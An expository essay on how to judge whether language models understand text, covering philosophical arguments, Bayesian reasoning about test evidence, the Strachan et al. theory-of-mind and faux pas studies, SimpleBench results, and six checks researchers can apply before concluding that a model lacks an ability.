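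Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that meaning comes largely from conceptual role, which is how a concept relates to other concepts. Words such as "unicorn" and "nevertheless" have meanings although there is nothing in the world to point to, and a person can know a great deal about quarks without ever having seen one. That person knows how quarks relate to other concepts, and text contains many of these relations. On this view, a model can understand a word to the extent that its internal states are related in the right ways. Critics reply that some concepts must also be connected to things in the world, because otherwise the same relations could equally well describe a different world.

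In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a given length and looks up each reply. It would converse as well as a person but do no thinking of its own. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behavior as well as on the behavior itself.

Nobody could build Block's machine, which would have to store every sensible conversation. If a conversation lasts 1,000 words and ten words would make sense at each point, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ conversations to store, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real model that can talk sensibly about almost anything must therefore be doing something that takes less storage than looking up whole conversations. Block's argument shows that behavior can never prove understanding, but behavior can still be good evidence of it.

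Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer suggested in 2023 that people and language models may understand in different ways. People rely on compact concepts and ideas about causes, which let them cope with new situations after little experience. Models draw on statistical patterns in far more text than anyone could read. Each kind of understanding could suit different problems, so asking which kind a task needs may be more useful than asking whether a model "really" understands. But this approach needs a way to decide which kinds of success count as understanding, since otherwise a pocket calculator's correct answers would count too.

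Schlangen adds a social requirement that comprehension scores don't directly test. In everyday life, someone who claims to have understood takes on a responsibility to give reasons and answer for mistakes. He thinks language models may be able to *model* understanding but doubts that they can make such commitments without people behind them.

### Results that should raise confidence

Some sceptical explanations of a high score make testable predictions, which partly answers the objection that sceptics will explain away any score. If a model scored well because the test items were in its training data, it should do worse on new items. If it relied on a shortcut, it should fail when the shortcut points to the wrong answer. A sceptic who proposes one of these explanations should become less confident in it if the model passes the relevant test.

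How much each result should count depends on what one thinks understanding is:

| Result | Conceptual role | Form and meaning | Inner processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level accuracy on new items, including ones that defeat known shortcuts | Strong evidence | Little, if the model learned only from text | Some, because simple lookup becomes unlikely |
| Correct definitions, examples and uses of the same concept | Strong, because these connections are what matters | Little, for the same reason | Some |
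| Correct use of language to act on real objects and meet a speaker's needs | Some | Strong | Some |
| Proof that the model builds a representation of the scene and uses it to answer | Strong | Some, if the representation is linked to the world | Strong |

The table omits human-like errors because none of these views requires them. Such errors do matter for the claim that a model reads as people do. If a model makes them, a test designed for people is also more trustworthy when used on that model, because the test's designers will have planned for the errors it is likely to make.

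Several results together can be much stronger evidence of understanding than one. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all models without understanding would pass the original test, a quarter of those would also pass on new items, and a fifth of the models that passed both would also apply the same concepts correctly. Only one in 40 models without understanding would pass all three. If every model with understanding passes, someone who initially gave a model a 50% chance of understanding should raise that to about 98% after it passes all three. Someone who initially gave it a one in a thousand chance should raise that to only about 4%. They agree about the evidence, so the difference comes entirely from their initial estimates.

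The calculation holds only if the later tests differ enough from the first. If the same shortcut works on all three, every model that passes the first will pass the others, and the extra tests add no evidence.

Someone who thinks a certain kind of model cannot understand assigns zero probability to its understanding, and no number of passed tests will raise that probability. This position is consistent if it rests on a definition of understanding, such as one that requires contact with the world. But then a model's failures aren't evidence for the position either, because the model would lack understanding by that definition whatever its score.

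## What a score below the human level shows

Failing a comprehension test counts strongly against understanding only if a model that understood would probably have passed. Suppose we think a model has a 50% chance of understanding before it takes the test. If 90% of models that understand would pass and 20% of those that don't would, a failure lowers that chance to 11%. If an awkward answer format would let only half of the models that understand pass, a failure lowers it only to 38%.

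### Limits on people and limits on machines

Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers too often treat a machine's poor performance as proof that it lacks competence. They rarely do this with people. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" almost certainly knows the past tense of "swim", though some failures do show a lack of knowledge, as when an English speaker can't follow a sentence in Mandarin.

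Psychologists who study infants and animals have methods for telling these cases apart. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know things fall, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed babies objects that seemed to float, they stared longer than at supported ones, which suggests they expected the objects to fall. Chimpanzees raised near people don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers tried to teach American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, so chimpanzees probably do differ from children in their ability to learn language.

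Limits on a machine can produce a gap in the same way. Some image-recognition networks, which had to choose from a fixed list of labels, labeled a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

Limits on people can also produce a gap between people and models. Tiny changes to a photograph of a cat can make a network label it a dog, while people see no difference. Researchers put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and looked for changes that would still fool the networks. The changes they found also made the cat look more like a dog to people, at least at a brief glance. Limits on people can also hide a gap. On the 40 questions about who did what to whom, people beat GPT-4 when they could reread the text but not when they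 couldn't.

Firestone recommends giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or adapting the task to each. Psychologists who study how different species learn from rewards adapt the task by giving rats water and children stickers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar adaptation for language models. A base model may be unable to answer a question about a character's false belief in the required format but still give the right continuation a higher probability than the wrong one.

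### An inflated picture of people

Researchers sometimes excuse people's errors and count the same errors against models. In a standard false-belief story, a character hides an object and leaves, and someone else moves it. The test-taker has to say where the character who left will look for it. Critics found that ChatGPT often failed when they changed a detail, such as by making the containers transparent, and they doubted that it was tracking beliefs at all. They assumed such changes would not trouble people.

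In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues gave altered false-belief stories to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. These people may have followed the familiar script or overlooked that a character can see into a transparent box, so their failures don't show that they can't understand false beliefs. The models could have failed for either reason too.

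Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, calls this kind of bias "anthropofabulation". It occurs when researchers define an ability by its human version and also overestimate how well people perform. Buckner first described it in research on animals. In some studies that compared apes with children, the children sat on a familiar caregiver's lap, while the chimpanzees faced strangers through Plexiglas. Researchers who assumed that human abilities don't depend on such support could easily overlook the difference.

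The bias can also affect definitions. Buckner cites critics who count learning as "real" only if the learner can justify it with formal definitions, as a mathematics student can in a proof. By that standard, children don't really learn to walk or talk. Critics can also tighten such a definition whenever a machine meets it, so that no test result could count in the machine's favor.

Buckner deals mainly with images and games. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, makes the same criticism of grammar tests, where researchers may expect near-perfect accuracy from a model while dismissing people's mistakes as slips. A measured human baseline protects against part of this bias by replacing an imagined perfect reader with real ones, but researchers can still excuse people's errors and not the model's.

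### When to excuse an error

Millière and Rathkopf describe two forms of bias toward human standards. Auxiliary oversight is assuming that failure on a test always shows that a model lacks the ability. Mechanistic chauvinism is dismissing a successful method because people don't use it. A model can add if it has a general procedure for addition rather than a memorized table of sums, even if no person adds that way.

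Millière and Rathkopf list three kinds of obstacle that can make a competent model fail. One is an extra demand in the task, such as having to answer questions about grammar, which Hu and Frank compared with measuring the probabilities a model gives to sentences. A competent model can also do worse than people if the people were better prepared for the test. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had seen.

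The second obstacle is too little computation. Huginn, an experimental model, can repeat its internal processing a variable number of times before answering. Its makers gave it a sentence about putting glow sticks in mason jars, in which someone "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". The model preferred "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the right answer, after more. A single item with two options is weak evidence, since a model that was guessing might also make that switch. But Huginn's scores on whole reasoning tests also rose with more repetitions.

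The third is interference inside the model. Researchers trained a small network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. They found that the network had formed a general procedure for such sums while it still got new ones wrong, because answers it had memorized were interfering. Its accuracy rose after further training removed the memorized answers. The researchers could find the procedure in the network itself, so they did not have to guess at a hidden ability.

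With enough ingenuity, however, someone defending a model's competence can attribute any failure to some other obstacle. They can blame the format of a yes/no question, for example, or say the model needed more time on an open one. If no possible failure would count against the claim that a model is competent, the claim is untestable, just like a definition of "real" learning that no machine could meet.

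Millière and Rathkopf limit such excuses with two conditions. The obstacle must actually lower performance, and it must be separate from the ability being tested. A dispute about analogies shows that the second condition can be hard to judge. In one type of puzzle, if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ, because the last letter moves two places forward. Models did well on these puzzles but worse when Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models do badly without tools. But people also have to keep track of positions to solve it, and one could argue that an analogy test should measure exactly this ability to apply a familiar relation to an unfamiliar order.

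A stricter standard would require four kinds of evidence before anyone excuses an error:

1. The model's score rises when researchers remove the obstacle, including on items that played no part in suggesting the excuse.
2. Someone could have the ability under test and still struggle with the obstacle.
3. The change doesn't give the answer away, so a model that ignores the text would still fail.
4. People who face the same obstacle get the same allowance.

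In the shuffled-alphabet dispute, the first condition implies that if counting is the problem, a model that can use a computer program to count should do about as well on the shuffled alphabet as on the ordinary one.

### GPT-4 and social blunders

Strachan and colleagues give a good example of how to test an excuse for a low score. In 2023 they compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the largest Llama 2 chat model with people on five tests of reasoning about what others think, feel and intend. Each model took every test in 15 separate sessions. The 250 people were native English speakers recruited through Prolific, and about 50 took each test. In the table, "above" and "below" mean a statistically significant difference from people.

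| Test | What the test-taker works out | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Where a character will look for an object that someone has moved | near perfect, like people | near perfect, like people | near perfect, like people |
| Irony | Whether a speaker believes their own remark | above | below | below |
| Hints | What a speaker indirectly wants | above | similar | below |
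| Strange stories | Why a character says something that isn't literally true | above | similar | below |
| Faux pas | Whether a speaker knew the fact that made a remark hurtful | below | far below | above |

GPT-4's leads on irony and hints were only just significant (p = 0.040 for each). To check for contamination, Strachan and colleagues wrote new items for every test except irony, whose items were not publicly available. GPT-4 did about as well on the new items as on the published ones.

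In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 correctly identified that Jill would be hurt, but typically replied that the story didn't make clear what Lisa knew. Only two of 349 responses from the GPT models stated that a speaker did know.

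Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. The models might be unable to infer what the speaker knew. They might identify several possibilities but be unable to determine which was most likely. Or they might identify the most likely possibility but avoid committing to it.

To find out, the researchers asked whether the speaker *more likely* knew or didn't know. GPT-4 now answered every item correctly. GPT-3.5 also improved, but failed to recognize the faux pas on about 9% of items. This fits the third explanation, but "didn't know" was the right answer to every question, so a model that always gave that answer would also have scored 100%.

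#### Stories in which the speaker does know

The researchers therefore wrote six new stories, each with three endings. In one story, Amanda meets Michael, a former classmate, at a school reunion. In the first ending, she tells him she hopes a certain awkward boy who wrote poetry isn't there, apparently unaware that she is talking to him. In the second, which is neutral, she asks where the bar is. In the third, she asks whether he still writes poetry, which implies that she recognizes him.

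In this experiment, 900 new participants answered one item each, and each model answered every item 15 times. Both people and GPT-4 chose "didn't know" more often for the faux pas version than for the neutral version, and "knew" more often when the remark implied knowledge. A fixed preference for one answer couldn't produce this pattern, so GPT-4 must have used information in the stories.

GPT-4 was still more hesitant than people, though. These are the answers that endorsed neither possibility:

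| Version of the story | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker seems not to know | 11 of 303 (4%) | 6 of 90 (7%) |
| Neutral | 28 of 303 (9%) | 42 of 90 (47%) |
| The speaker seems to know | 0 of 298 (0%) | 17 of 90 (19%) |

The model's low score on the original test is therefore good evidence that it answered differently from people, but not that it couldn't make the inference. Strachan and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's training against false statements made the model cautious, though they couldn't test this.

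Llama 2 had scored 100% on the original faux pas test in all but one session. On the new stories, its answers did not differ significantly between the neutral version and the one that implied knowledge. For every story, it also reported that someone had said something inappropriate, even when Amanda only asked about the bar. Its high score may therefore have come largely from a tendency to assume blunders and ignorance. This tendency doesn't fully explain its answers, because it chose "didn't know" more often for the faux pas than for the neutral version.

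The published rules for the original test require a test-taker to first say that someone made an inappropriate remark. Several people denied this, apparently because they didn't want to blame a speaker who had merely forgotten something, so Strachan and colleagues made an allowance for them by scoring only the question about what the speaker knew. GPT-4's answer of "unclear" still counted as an error, although the story doesn't specify what the speaker knew. The researchers report that their results also held under other scoring rules, including one that gave credit for mentioning the right answer as a possibility.

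### Gaps that survive the checks

Some gaps between human and machine performance remain after researchers have ruled out the obvious alternative explanations. Firestone cites a 2018 study by Kim, Ricci and Serre, who trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different. All nine stayed at or near chance. People learn one such problem from about six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million.

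The researchers had ruled out poor eyesight as an explanation for the failure. The answer format couldn't explain it either, because people and networks had the same two options. Ducklings and pigeons can do similar tasks, so the task wasn't specially suited to people. Firestone concludes that these networks probably lacked the ability, but allows that a better test might still reveal it. The networks were designed for images and are now long out of date, so the result isn't evidence of how well today's language models read.

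A possible example is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026), which groups elementary problems into families of four related versions. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but on average they got all four versions right in only 85.8% of families. Much of that drop is expected, because a test-taker who is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89). People's scores would drop in the same way, so 85.8% should be compared with a human score for whole families.

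The visual problems are better evidence of a lasting weakness. They accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with them than with text problems, so too little computation is unlikely to explain the errors. But this weakness is more in interpreting images than in reading text.

### SimpleBench

Several gaps in text comprehension have closed as models improved, including those on Winograd schemas and on the 40 questions about who did what to whom. The gap has lasted longer on SimpleBench, which has trick questions and everyday reasoning problems. Its 213 questions have six options each. In 2024 OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7%, against 83.7% for people. By November 2025, SimpleBench listed Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 76.4%.

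In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was still just below the human baseline on the SimpleBench leaderboard. By September 8, Claude Fable 5.1 had passed it with 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro with 86.5%. The title of SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* is therefore out of date.

The new lead is as uncertain as the old one. The baseline comes from nine native English speakers who each answered 25 random questions, for 225 answers in all. Even if we treat those answers as independent, the human score has a margin of error of about five points, which is more than the models' lead of about three. The margin also doesn't account for the chance that these nine people were unusually good or bad at the task, as with TASE's three speakers per language.

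The instructions may also matter. The standard prompt asks most models to think step by step, and it describes the model as an expert who always picks "the most realistic answer". That description is a useful hint on trick questions because it suggests which kind of reading the answer key counts as correct. Each model's reported score is also an average over five runs on every question, so it is much more precise than the human score. The results show that the best models have caught up with this small group, but researchers would need to test many more people, using the same instructions, to find out whether the models read such questions better than people in general.

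### Six checks for anyone who finds a gap

If the model still scores below humans after all of the following checks, that is good evidence that it lacks the ability. If one of the checks removes the gap, that check shows what caused the low score.

1. **Format.** Let the model answer in another way, for example by choosing an option instead of writing freely, and give it room to reason. Where its probabilities are available, compare them for the right and wrong answers. If only one format produces the gap, the claim should be limited to that format.
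2. **Instructions.** Give people and the model the same explanation and practice examples. Say whether they should answer with what is certain or with what is most likely, since that distinction accounted for GPT-4's low score on faux pas.
3. **Answer key.** Read the items that the model missed, and have people who haven't seen the key answer them. As Ying and colleagues found, people often disagree with published keys, so some of a model's "errors" may be answers that most people would give.
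4. **Human variation.** Report how widely individual people's scores vary, and calculate a margin of error for the gap. A model that scores below the average person may still score above a third of the participants.
5. **Altered items.** Write new versions in which the right answer changes, including some on which a habit such as always answering "no" would fail. Give them to people as well.
6. **Newer models.** Repeat the test on current models before making a claim about language models in general. If they pass, the gap was a fact about the older models.
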